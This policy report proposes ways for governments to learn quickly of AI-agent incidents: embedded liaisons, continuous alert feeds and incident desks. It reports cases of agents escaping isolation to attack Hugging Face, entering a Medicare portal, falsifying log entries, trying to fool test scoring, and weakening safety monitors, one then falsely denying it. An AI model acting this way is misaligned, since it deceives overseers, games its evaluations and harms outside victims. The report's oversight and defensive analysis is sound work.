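The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour and reasoning, one added at OpenAI's request. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its own investigation and repairs. OpenAI also chose the period covered, which formally began on 26 June, although almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore had no mandate to judge the two decisions that would have interested a government most: to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and to restart it after the server takeover that staff found on 5 July.

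The investigators still learned that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also read the agents' written reasoning, which was available only to people with access to OpenAI's records. It suggested that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. Hugging Face had concluded, and many people believed, that the agents wanted to steal the test answers.

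The most worrying finding for anyone who hopes to supervise agents through their logs is that the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of their records. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious trials, though they might have missed subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to intend to deceive people. That affects whether the incident was reportable under SB 53, which covers deception "against the frontier developer". Lawyers could dispute whether fooling an automated scorer counts, but they would have much less evidence without the investigation.

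Critics fairly complain about the investigation's terms. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look at only one week, and Mowshowitz objected that they hadn't received material about the German wiki. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the investigation's basic scope and terms. For example, it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it, and they praise its staff as forthcoming.

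This was a good result for a voluntary arrangement that three organisations negotiated during a crisis. But it was no use as a warning, because the report came out on 26 August, 46 days after the break-in, and the investigators did not work for any government. They also relied on OpenAI's staff, which may make the arrangement hard to repeat after the company's disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who had been a point of contact for METR.

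### Proposals for a government presence

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the US government place auditors in companies whose AI systems affect national security. These auditors would work like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors and have privileged access to security-relevant information. The government would also interview developers' employees regularly, staff a hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and set up an emergency unit that could alert national security advisers.

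The paper illustrates the need for on-site officials with a scenario in which a company uses a new model to automate its own research until nobody can control the process. Some employees are worried about national security but don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. An official stationed at the company would solve much of that problem. If she worked for a federal agency, talking to her would also be legally safer than talking to a private evaluator such as METR, because SB 53 protects some reports to federal authorities but none to private evaluators.

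More recent proposals mostly favour private evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators work inside developers continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman has promised them employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

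Under that plan, evaluators would take serious concerns to a senior employee and then to the company's board or another oversight body. They would go to a government only if those steps failed to resolve a particularly serious concern. This process is reasonable for a weakness in a company's monitoring, which may take weeks to repair, but much too slow for an agent that is already inside somebody else's network. In that case, an agreement should let evaluators call an official immediately.

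*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute already test models before release. But testing a finished model is different from watching how a company uses it internally. Charnock and colleagues describe METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. That suggests neither institute had done one before then, although either could have placed staff in a company for another purpose without announcing it.

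### What a liaison would need

A government liaison would need a security clearance, because without one her agency might be unable to tell her about a threat to the company. The vetting would also give the company a reason to trust her with its secrets.

An official stationed inside a company would need to see its alerts as they arrived, including those that staff had dismissed, and how staff had explained each one. A weekly summary would show her only what the company judged important. She would also have to be reachable outside office hours. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the break-in at Hugging Face all came at weekends.

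A liaison who saw the alert of 27 June might still not have reported it. OpenAI's staff had an explanation, and she could easily have accepted it, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse accepted their plant's explanations. A written list of events that she must report would help. If the rules had required her to call her agency whenever an agent reached a network it wasn't supposed to reach, she would have had to call on 27 June even if the explanation convinced her. When the second alert came eight days later, officials would have had two related warnings and a good reason to ask why the company was about to restart the test.

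The call has to reach someone who can help. In a 2014 survey that Lochbaum reports, only 52% of the NRC's resident inspectors said they got timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions, and 20% couldn't easily identify whom to ask at headquarters. The liaison's managers also shouldn't be able to quietly soften her findings. A second GAO report titled *Bank Supervision* (2024) describes examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, who complained that managers had altered their conclusions without consulting them. A 24-hour desk that recorded each call word for word would address both problems.

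An official stationed inside a company would need to move to another post before she came to see its staff as her colleagues. NRC inspectors can stay at one nuclear plant for no more than seven years, and the agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees. GAO recommended that the FDIC consider rotating the managers who oversee large banks. The FDIC disagreed, arguing that these managers were a safeguard against its examiners getting too close to banks.

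A seven-year term seems far too long in AI. But a liaison needs time to learn a company's systems, so two people on overlapping terms of two or three years might work better than one who leaves soon after learning them. Rotation alone won't prevent misplaced trust, because it can extend beyond the inspectors on site. The NRC as a whole regarded the owner of Davis-Besse as a good performer.

### Secrets, staffing and state influence

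Developers' most obvious objection is that someone who works in the building will overhear confidential things unrelated to her job and might later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before they join a rival. These measures are sensible, and a liaison could accept them all. They also suggest supervising evaluators' activity, but employees will be less willing to confide in an official if the company can see whom she talks to. The NRC's rule on private offices is a better model for those conversations.

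Software could limit what a liaison sees. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which discusses how to enforce a possible agreement to limit AI research, suggests that an AI system could screen a developer's code and show inspectors only findings that bear on compliance. The same approach could work for alerts, but the paper warns that the screening system might be open to manipulation or even try to sabotage the checks. Those risks, and the mistakes that the investigators' AI tools made at OpenAI, are reasons to let a liaison open the original records when something looks odd.

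Staffing is harder. Keeping one liaison on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. Covering six companies would then take 30 people, a fifth of the NRC's total in 2022. Even at the roughly $557,000 a year that a typical Anthropic engineer reports earning, their pay would total about $17 million a year. The government could afford that, but no normal civil service pay scale includes salaries that high. An on-call rota would need fewer people, and secondments from national laboratories might supply some of them.

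*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that governments would struggle to do most audits themselves, because AI changes quickly and the work demands deep technical knowledge. This is a strong argument against relying on officials to evaluate models. A liaison has a narrower job, which is to recognise when an alert needs attention and know which specialist to call. Even this takes training, as Davis-Besse showed.

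The other concern in the paper is concentrated power. If private organisations do most of the auditing, no single institution controls AI oversight. Politicians could use an official who works inside a developer every day to pressure the company over its models' outputs or its choice of customers, and a future government might use the official to collect commercial secrets for a favoured rival. These risks are real, and good intentions at the start would do little to prevent them.

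A law could reduce the risks by giving the liaison a right to see records and pass on warnings but no authority over research or products. It could also restrict what her agency may do with the information and require the agency to publish how often she raised an alarm. Keeping private evaluators alongside her would help too, because they could object publicly if she exceeded her role. Leaving governments out altogether is also risky, and *Frontier AI Auditing* itself warns that audits without public oversight could turn into "compliance theater".

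### How much an official in the building could add

A liaison could almost eliminate the time between a company noticing an incident and a government hearing of it. In the Medicare case, a liaison who told the Australian government on day 54, when OpenAI had documented the entry, would have cut the 92-day delay by 38 days, or 41%. But OpenAI's systems are in the United States and its liaison would probably be American, so Australia would have depended on her agency to pass on the news. She could have done little to shorten the first 54 days, because there was no alert for her to read.

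In the Hugging Face case, a liaison could have warned the government up to 14 days before the break-in. Employees could in theory have done the same, but they would have had to go against their colleagues, whereas giving such a warning would have been an ordinary part of a liaison's job.

A liaison's warnings should attribute incidents accurately and include few false alarms, because she can check the company's records before she calls. She is independent of the company's judgement but still relies on its monitoring tools. If she reported nothing for a month, a government could reasonably infer that no alert had met the triggers for reporting, but agents could still have misbehaved without setting off such an alert.

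Placing inspectors inside AI companies would be politically difficult. A nuclear plant must accept inspectors as a condition of its licence to operate. AI developers need no such licence in the United States, so Congress would have to require them to accept inspectors, or they would have to volunteer. The government has also been reducing inspections elsewhere. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved changes that it expects to cut its routine inspection hours by 38%. But it kept at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, which suggests that it values them even when under pressure to do less.

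The NRC's programme was small until Three Mile Island and covered every operating site two years later. The intrusions of 2026 have led developers to promise to host private evaluators, and governments could build on those promises before a worse accident happens. They could ask developers to let embedded evaluators phone a named official at any hour, without the company's consent, whenever an agent appears to have entered someone else's systems. Companies that have already agreed to give evaluators employee-level access would find this request awkward to refuse.

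## Agreements for continuous monitoring

Under a continuous monitoring agreement, a company agrees in advance to send certain telemetry or alerts to an outside body, and the data then flow without a new decision each time. This would rely less on an official stationed inside the company, who still has to see an alert, understand it and decide to report it. No published agreement commits an AI developer to send data to a government in this way. Two older American programmes, for nuclear reactors and infrastructure networks, come close.

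### A reactor link that waits for the operator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Emergency Response Data System connects each plant's computers to the agency's operations centre. When the link is on, it sends selected readings every 15 to 60 seconds, covering the reactor core, the cooling system, the containment building, radiation levels and the local weather. The NRC made the system compulsory in 1991, to supplement phone calls in which a busy operator had to read out numbers.

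The link is normally off. Under the 1991 rule, an operator must activate it within an hour of declaring an "alert", the second-lowest of four emergency classes, or a higher class. So the government gets live data only after the company has decided that there is an emergency, a weakness the AI reporting laws share.

The NRC reduces this problem by leaving operators little to decide. Each plant has written thresholds, such as a radiation level, and must declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its instruments showing that it has crossed one. So even a slow plant should have the link running within 75 minutes. But this works only if the staff understand their instruments. The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m., and the plant didn't declare an emergency until just before 7. A link that depended on the declaration would have stayed off for nearly three hours while the operators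 misread what was happening. It would also have stayed off during the years of corrosion at Davis-Besse, because nobody saw an emergency to declare.

An AI feed that started only when the developer declared an incident would have the same gap. It would add detail to the developer's report, but the government wouldn't learn of the incident any sooner.

### Sensors that are always on

CISA's CyberSentry programme doesn't require a declaration. When a company that operates critical infrastructure signs an agreement to take part, CISA continuously monitors its networks for signs of intruders, whether or not the company has noticed anything. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2021 and kept participation voluntary.

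CyberSentry is the better model for AI, but AI developers would have less reason to join such a program than companies have to join CyberSentry. A power company that signs up is a potential victim and gets free help against attackers. An AI developer would be letting the government watch the developer's own systems for misconduct, and would get much less in return.

The programme has also had trouble getting its data analysed. In July 2025 Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which analysed CyberSentry data for the government, told a House subcommittee that the laboratory had stopped because its funding agreement had expired. The sensors were still collecting data. CISA said that the programme remained fully operational, but at least one group of trained analysts had stopped examining the data for a time.

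### What AI companies have agreed to so far

Governments have mostly gained access to AI models rather than to records of what the models do. The blog post *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department reached agreements in May 2026 to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests the most capable models before deployment, according to a minister's written answer of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

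Even an excellent pre-release evaluation does not monitor what the developer does with the model afterwards. METR's *Updates*, the evaluator's list of its publications, dates its summary of a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June. The next day, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the cybersecurity test that used that model, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

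Companies can also decline a test. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to the British institute. The relationship survived, since the company was still praising its work with the institute in December. But if an agreement lets a company skip a model, the skipped model could be the one the government most needs to test.

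The voluntary framework in President Trump's order of 2 June has similar limits. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes it as a pre-release review for "covered frontier models" that gives the government access up to 30 days before a public release. It doesn't cover models that are never released. The agent in the Medicare portal ran on an experimental model that OpenAI kept for internal use, so the framework would have given no warning of that intrusion.

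The White House accord of 29 September gets closer to continuous monitoring, but only inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
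3. an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
4. a committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else

The reports stop at the board. The accord requires nobody to tell a government anything, and it creates no new regulatory duties.

On 3 December the White House added deadlines to the pledges and listed SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

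The accord could still be useful to governments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites a White House statement that the controls are meant to ensure that models don't access technical systems "in unexpected ways". That phrase describes the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions fairly well. If the companies keep their promises, by February they will have systems that look for the right events, and will only need to connect them to an official.

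### An outsider with the company's data

METR has had deeper access than any of these arrangements provide. For its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

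This study had an end date, and the data went to a private nonprofit with no duty to alert anyone in government. Officials got the published version, from which Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

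Anthropic's risk policy includes an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. A government that had received the underlying figures every month could have asked about them in August, though it would have needed people able to interpret them.

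Anthropic has since made the access more lasting. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public data for a report in May, which documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Developers are evidently willing to let some outsiders see their incidents, though so far they have mostly chosen outsiders who aren't officials.

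| Arrangement | Do data flow continuously? | Who receives them? | Must anyone alert the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Data System | Only after the operator declares an emergency | The NRC | Yes, the operator |
| CyberSentry | Yes | CISA | The government is already watching |
| Government testing agreements | No, each test covers one model | US or UK testing institutes | No published duty |
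| June 2026 framework | No, it covers up to 30 days before a release | US government | No |
| White House accord | Only inside the company | Internal team, auditor and board committee | No |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | No, it lasted eleven weeks | METR | No |

### What a minimal feed would contain

A feed that reports plain facts, such as that a safety system halted a job at 14:10, doesn't need the evidence that METR saw. Cotra, who also took part in the investigation at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. That is a good reason to be sceptical of an auditor's certificate, but it matters less for a feed of plain facts.

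Five kinds of record would probably be enough to start with:

- **Halted job:** a safety system or a member of staff stopped a training run or test because of what a model did.
- **Containment alert:** an agent reached, or tried to reach, a network or account outside its permitted area.
- **Monitor change:** someone or something switched off a monitoring tool or made it less sensitive.
- **Staff report:** an employee opened an internal incident report on any of these subjects.
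- **Heartbeat:** a short message every minute that confirms the monitors are running.

Each record would include the time, the kind of event, a code for the job and whether the job was still running. It would leave out what users typed, what the model wrote and how the model works. An official who needed more information would call the company.

Suppose OpenAI had been sending such a feed on Saturday 27 June, and that its monitoring tool flagged the agents' network activity at 2 p.m. (the actual hour isn't public). The alert could have travelled like this:

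1. At 2:00 the monitoring tool raises the alert for OpenAI's on-call staff, and the same software sends a record to the government desk.
2. At 2:01 the desk's computer confirms that the record really came from OpenAI and files it as a containment alert on a running job.
3. At 2:15 the job is still running, so the computer pages the duty officer. Nobody at OpenAI has had to decide whether the event is reportable.
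4. At 2:20 the officer phones OpenAI's on-call number. The engineer explains that the activity comes from a cybersecurity test and that the team sees no need to stop it.
5. At 2:40 the officer records that explanation and passes the case to a specialist.

The specialist, like a liaison, might have accepted the explanation, but the server takeover on 5 July would have given the specialist a second record to compare with the first. In reality, OpenAI did not know of its role before 20 July, 23 days after the first alert, so the government could not have learned of it from the company sooner.

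Waiting 15 minutes before paging someone is one way to keep the desk from being overwhelmed. If six companies each produced 50 containment alerts a day, the desk would receive 300 a day, or 9,000 in a 30-day month. At five minutes each, they would take 25 hours of work a day, slightly more than one person could do even at a desk staffed around the clock. It would be even harder for the officer to stay attentive through 8,999 alerts that aren't serious to catch the one in the month that is. The computer should therefore page someone only when a job keeps running after an alert, when a second alert names the same job, or when the heartbeat stops. It can store the rest for later comparison.

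### When the monitors miss something

A feed can carry only incidents that people or monitoring systems at the company have detected. Yan and colleagues' 2025 analysis of cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that 38.3% of incident reports came from people. If AI developers' monitors performed as well as those in that study, a feed of machine alerts alone would leave out about 38 of every 100 known incidents.

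The true gap for agents is probably larger, because the study could count only incidents that somebody eventually reported. Customers tend to complain when a service stops working, but an agent that quietly copies a file from someone else's website may give nobody a reason to complain.

Including staff reports would recover much of the missing 38%, since an engineer who spots a problem normally opens an incident report anyway. But it wouldn't have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to find the Medicare intrusion.

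Agents can also interfere with the monitors. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the reason, if a weakened monitor sends nothing, an official relying on its feed could wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

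If a monitor stops, its heartbeat message stops too, and the missing message triggers a call. The heartbeat doesn't catch a monitor that keeps running but has become less sensitive. To detect that, the company could regularly stage a harmless event that should set off an alert, and the desk could check that the alert arrives. The feed should also come from machines that the agents cannot change. METR similarly argued in October that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as "security-critical infrastructure".

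Outside testing has shown why this matters. In three-week exercises at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, people from METR tried to defeat the companies' internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses at each. Someone from Redwood Research joined them for the OpenAI exercise.

A feed gives the company a motive to make its monitors less sensitive, which is perhaps the best argument against one. If every alert brings a call from an official, an engineer tired of the calls can raise the threshold for an alert. Recording changes to the monitors would expose the crudest attempts. It would help more if alerts carried no penalties and officials worried more about a company that never sent any.

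### Privacy, secrets and a tempting target

A developer's logs contain its users' questions, documents and sometimes medical histories. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names doesn't fully protect users, because researchers have re-identified people in data that companies had tried to anonymise. It is safer not to send users' data. A first version of the feed could cover only tests, training and the developer's internal use, which involve no customer data and are where most of the known 2026 incidents began. It would miss misbehaviour by agents that customers run, so governments would have to rely on victims and the public to learn of it.

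Trade secrets have already caused a dispute between Anthropic and a House of Commons committee on business and science. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. Anthropic's UK head, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the redacted material could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. In a letter with the same title, Byrne (2026) replied that day that reasons for not publishing the material, even if good, did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for the report by 11 December.

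Both are partly right. A research shortcut could be very valuable to a rival, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. But Anthropic has already shown the material to METR, so it doesn't regard all sharing as too dangerous. The argument is also much weaker for a minimal feed, because knowing that a job halted on Tuesday afternoon wouldn't help a competitor train a better model. Over several months the records might reveal roughly how many large jobs a company runs, but regularly replacing the job codes would make that harder to work out.

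Some alerts could move share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in June that they had filed confidentially to go public, according to CFO Dive. An official could learn on a Saturday that a company has lost control of its agents, before its shares trade again on Monday, so people with access to the feed shouldn't be allowed to trade AI shares.

The collected alerts would attract spies and criminals as well, because they would show where containment was failing at six companies. The danger is real. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

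A one-way connection can make a feed less exposed, because someone who breaks into the government desk can't use it to enter a developer's network. The desk should also delete routine records after a few months. An intruder might still send false alerts to cause a panic, so the officer has another reason to phone the company before doing anything else.

### Fast, fairly independent and easy to cancel

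Once a monitor has raised an alert, a feed could inform an official within minutes on any day of the week, faster than any other channel. In the Medicare case, however, a staff report on 12 August would have saved 38 days, the same as a liaison inside OpenAI.

Attribution would rarely be a problem, since each record comes from a known company and names a particular job. The receiving agency wouldn't need the developer to judge what counts as an incident, though it would still rely on the developer's machines. If the heartbeat had continued and the staged alerts had arrived, a month without real alerts would be better evidence that no incident had occurred than a month without calls from victims or employees, though it would show only that the monitors had detected nothing.

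Agreements for continuous monitoring are politically difficult but possible. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making industry self-regulation the government's response to the year's incidents, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A live connection to an official goes against that approach. But Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called in July for agencies to have "visibility throughout the process" of testing (Office of Rep. Lieu, *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*). The accord also leaves room for later laws.

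It is unclear who should receive the data. According to Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena wrote that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Monitoring a data feed is easier than investigating an incident, and CISA has some experience with it, but the agency would need staff who understand AI agents.

A company could start without waiting for Congress. The accord's signatories have until 31 January to settle their minimum standards, which could require containment alerts to go to the external auditor as they happen, and from the auditor to a named official. Going through the auditor would add a step, and the auditor would need someone on duty at weekends, but companies that don't want the government connected directly to their systems might find it more acceptable.

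A company that joins a monitoring agreement voluntarily can also leave it, perhaps when its alerts become embarrassing. The agreement should therefore require 90 days' notice before the company stops the feed, and allow the agency to make that notice public.

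## Receiving, checking and acting on signals

Whichever channel a signal comes through, an official has to read it, find out whether it is true and decide what to do. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal sat unread for a day and a half, and most governments seem poorly prepared to do better. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. This was one of the clearest gaps, along with emergency response.

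### What happens at the desk

Suppose a water company in Ohio calls a government incident desk at 3:10 on a Sunday morning. Its engineers have just cut off an intruder that worked much faster than a person could, and they suspect an AI agent. The duty officer has five jobs. The time limits are suggestions and don't come from any existing law.

| Job | What the officer does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
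| Log | Writes down what the callers saw themselves and which records they are relying on | During the call |
| Sort | Asks whether anyone could still be in danger, and searches the log for similar reports | 10 minutes |
| Verify | Rings back on a number from a directory, and asks for exact times, internet addresses and a sample of the records | 30 minutes |
| Contact | Asks developers whether any of their agents were active at those addresses | 1 hour |
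| Escalate | Wakes an official who can demand records or halt a system | As soon as the danger looks real, even if the other jobs are unfinished |

The officer should put the same question to every developer whose agents could have done this, since nobody knows yet whose agent it was. Asking widely also protects employees who send tips, because a routine question to six companies about the whole weekend reveals much less than a specific question to one.

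The desk should warn others without waiting for the developers' answers. If 40 other utilities use the same software as the water company, the desk could send them a short notice and ask them to check their records from Saturday night. The check would take each utility perhaps an hour, and the replies would be evidence that doesn't depend on any developer.

The desk needs two seats, because an officer who is on the phone to one company can't answer another. Each seat takes about five people to staff, as a liaison post does, so ten could cover the whole country. Specialists in AI agents could be on call at home.

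### Who should run it

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, medicines and dams. Few systems handle both mandatory and voluntary reports well. Regulators generally receive the mandatory reports, because they can punish companies that fail to send them. Agencies without such powers tend to receive the voluntary ones, because people are more candid with officials who can't fine them.

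The best-known voluntary reporting system is in aviation. Pilots and other staff report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes identifying details. NASA has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. The railway regulator copied the design and had NASA run the railway version, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. AI developers might well respond more like the railway companies, since they compete fiercely and already keep many technical details secret.

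NASA's system can remove names from reports, but when a warning concerns a live intrusion, the duty officer has to keep the company's name so that she can ring the company. Wei and Heim leave out incidents that grow into emergencies, so their study is a better guide to learning from past incidents than to stopping one in progress.

A useful model for an emergency desk is the National Response Center, run by the US Coast Guard. It takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the agency responsible. With an AI version, a water company wouldn't have to work out whether to call the FBI, CISA or the state of California during an emergency. American cyber reporting is an example of what to avoid, because 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

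*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a government body needs to receive sensitive reports about AI: secure systems, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. No American agency clearly has all four. The most practical arrangement is probably a desk at CISA, which already takes reports of cyber incidents around the clock. Specialists from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models but can't give developers orders, would be on call.

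Other governments have to choose between building a new channel and using an existing one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer of their own. Ten of the twenty had no domestic rule, binding or voluntary, on reporting serious AI incidents. The EU created new channels for AI. South Korea uses its existing channel for financial incidents, while India and Israel mostly rely on channels for cyberattacks, financial crime and similar incidents.

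Using an existing reporting channel is quick, and the officials in charge already know the companies and have powers over them. But the channel usually still covers only the kinds of events it was set up for. Companies may not have to tell anyone about an agent that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment, however alarming its behaviour. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority dealt with this by telling the organisations that report to it to include suspicions involving generative AI or deepfakes. Cyber agencies could similarly tell organisations to report alarming behaviour by AI agents.

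New AI bodies, by contrast, tend to lack enforcement powers. Of the 31 that Schwab and colleagues counted, only four have them, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill. The survey also found no body in its sample whose job is to read reports about different companies' models together. A desk that received signals from every channel could do that.

### The danger of too many reports

The CyberTipline, the American reporting line for child sexual abuse material, shows how badly volume can damage a reporting system. A nonprofit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, runs it, and federal law requires online platforms to report such material when they become aware of it. In 2023 the line received 36.2 million reports, or about 99,000 a day. The Center marked about 64,000 of them, roughly one in 570, as urgent.

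In 2024 the total fell to 20.5 million reports, partly because the Center had begun to let platforms combine related reports, for example when thousands of people share the same viral image. Those reports covered about 29.2 million separate incidents.

Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed platform staff, police and employees of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children for their 2024 paper, *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They found that police often couldn't tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports could look the same even if one would lead to a child in danger and the other to nothing. Platforms often left out useful details or failed to mark an image as a widely shared meme. If a platform didn't say that a person had viewed a file, the Center and the police often couldn't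 open it without a warrant.

Software can send an AI desk thousands of alerts, and developers that feared a fine for not reporting would have the same reason as banks to report everything. The desk won't receive 99,000 reports a day any time soon, but it should still merge duplicates as they arrive and require senders to say whether a person has checked the evidence. It should also tell companies which of their reports were useful, so that they can send better ones.

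### What one alarm is worth

Even a good channel will produce mostly false alarms if real incidents are rare. Suppose the chance of a serious incident at a given company on a given day is 1 in 1,000, and a channel raises an alarm on 80% of days with an incident and 1% of days without one. About 93% of its alarms would then be false. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured these rates for AI incidents.

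The table follows 100,000 such days.

| | Days with an incident | Days without | Chance of a real incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| One channel raises an alarm | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| A second, independent channel also raises one | 64 | 10 | 86.5% |
| A second channel that reads the same logs also raises one | 76 | 899 | 7.8% |

An alarm is 80 times as likely on a day with an incident as on a day without one (80% divided by 1%). One alarm raises the odds of an incident from 1:999 to 80:999, a probability of 80/1,079, or 7.4%. A second independent alarm multiplies the odds by 80 again, to 6,400:999, a probability of 86.5%.

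The calculation for the second alarm holds only if the two channels err independently. Suppose a developer's monitoring tool wrongly flags a routine backup as an intrusion. The automatic feed sends an alert, an official stationed at the company sees it and calls the desk, and a worried employee sends a tip. All three messages stem from the same error, so the desk should count them as one piece of evidence. The last row of the table assumes that the second channel repeats 95% of the first one's correct alarms and 90% of its false ones. Even if it repeated 90% of the correct alarms and only half of the false ones, the chance of a real incident would be just 13%.

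The officer has to log which records each caller is relying on, because callers who rely on the same records don't independently confirm each other. A victim's server records and a developer's internal alert are fairly independent, as are a public web archive and a complaint to a cloud company. Feeds, liaisons and employees often draw on the same logs, so the desk shouldn't count their agreement as confirmation. All three are still worth having, because each can provide information when another is blocked.

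The starting odds also matter, and they can change quickly. After OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1 in 1,000 would have been far too low an estimate for that company. At 1 in 50, one alarm would mean a 62% chance of a real incident. A desk should therefore be quicker to act on a warning about a company that has just had an incident.

Waiting for a second channel to confirm the first also means missing more incidents. If two channels each detect 80% of incidents, independently of each other, both detect only 64%. A government that acted only when both channels reported an incident would fail to act on 36 of every 100, including 32 that one channel had detected.

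### Matching the response to the evidence

Governments can respond to a single alarm with steps that would do little harm if it were false, and save more harmful steps for when they have stronger evidence. A step is worth taking if the chance of a real incident, multiplied by the harm the step would then prevent, exceeds the chance of a false alarm, multiplied by the harm the step would then cause. In the example, a step taken after one alarm has to prevent about 12.5 times as much harm as it would cause if the alarm were false. After two independent alarms, it has to prevent only 0.16 times as much.

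A few phone calls might cost $500 in staff time, so after one alarm they would be worthwhile if they could prevent about $6,200 of damage. Shutting down a popular model for a day might cost its users $50 million. That would be worthwhile only if it could prevent more than about $620 million of damage after one alarm, or about $8 million after two independent alarms.

| Evidence | Reasonable steps | How the step ends |
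|---|---|---|
| One signal | Ring the developer and possible victims, ask them to keep their records, and search the other channels | Nothing to undo |
| One signal that the developer can't explain | Ask the developer to pause the job in question, and warn others who could be affected | The developer restarts the job |
| Two independent signals | Demand records, and order the developer to halt the job or cut it off from the internet for 72 hours | The order expires |
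| A confirmed incident that the developer can't contain | Suspend the model for some or all users | Officials lift the order in stages |

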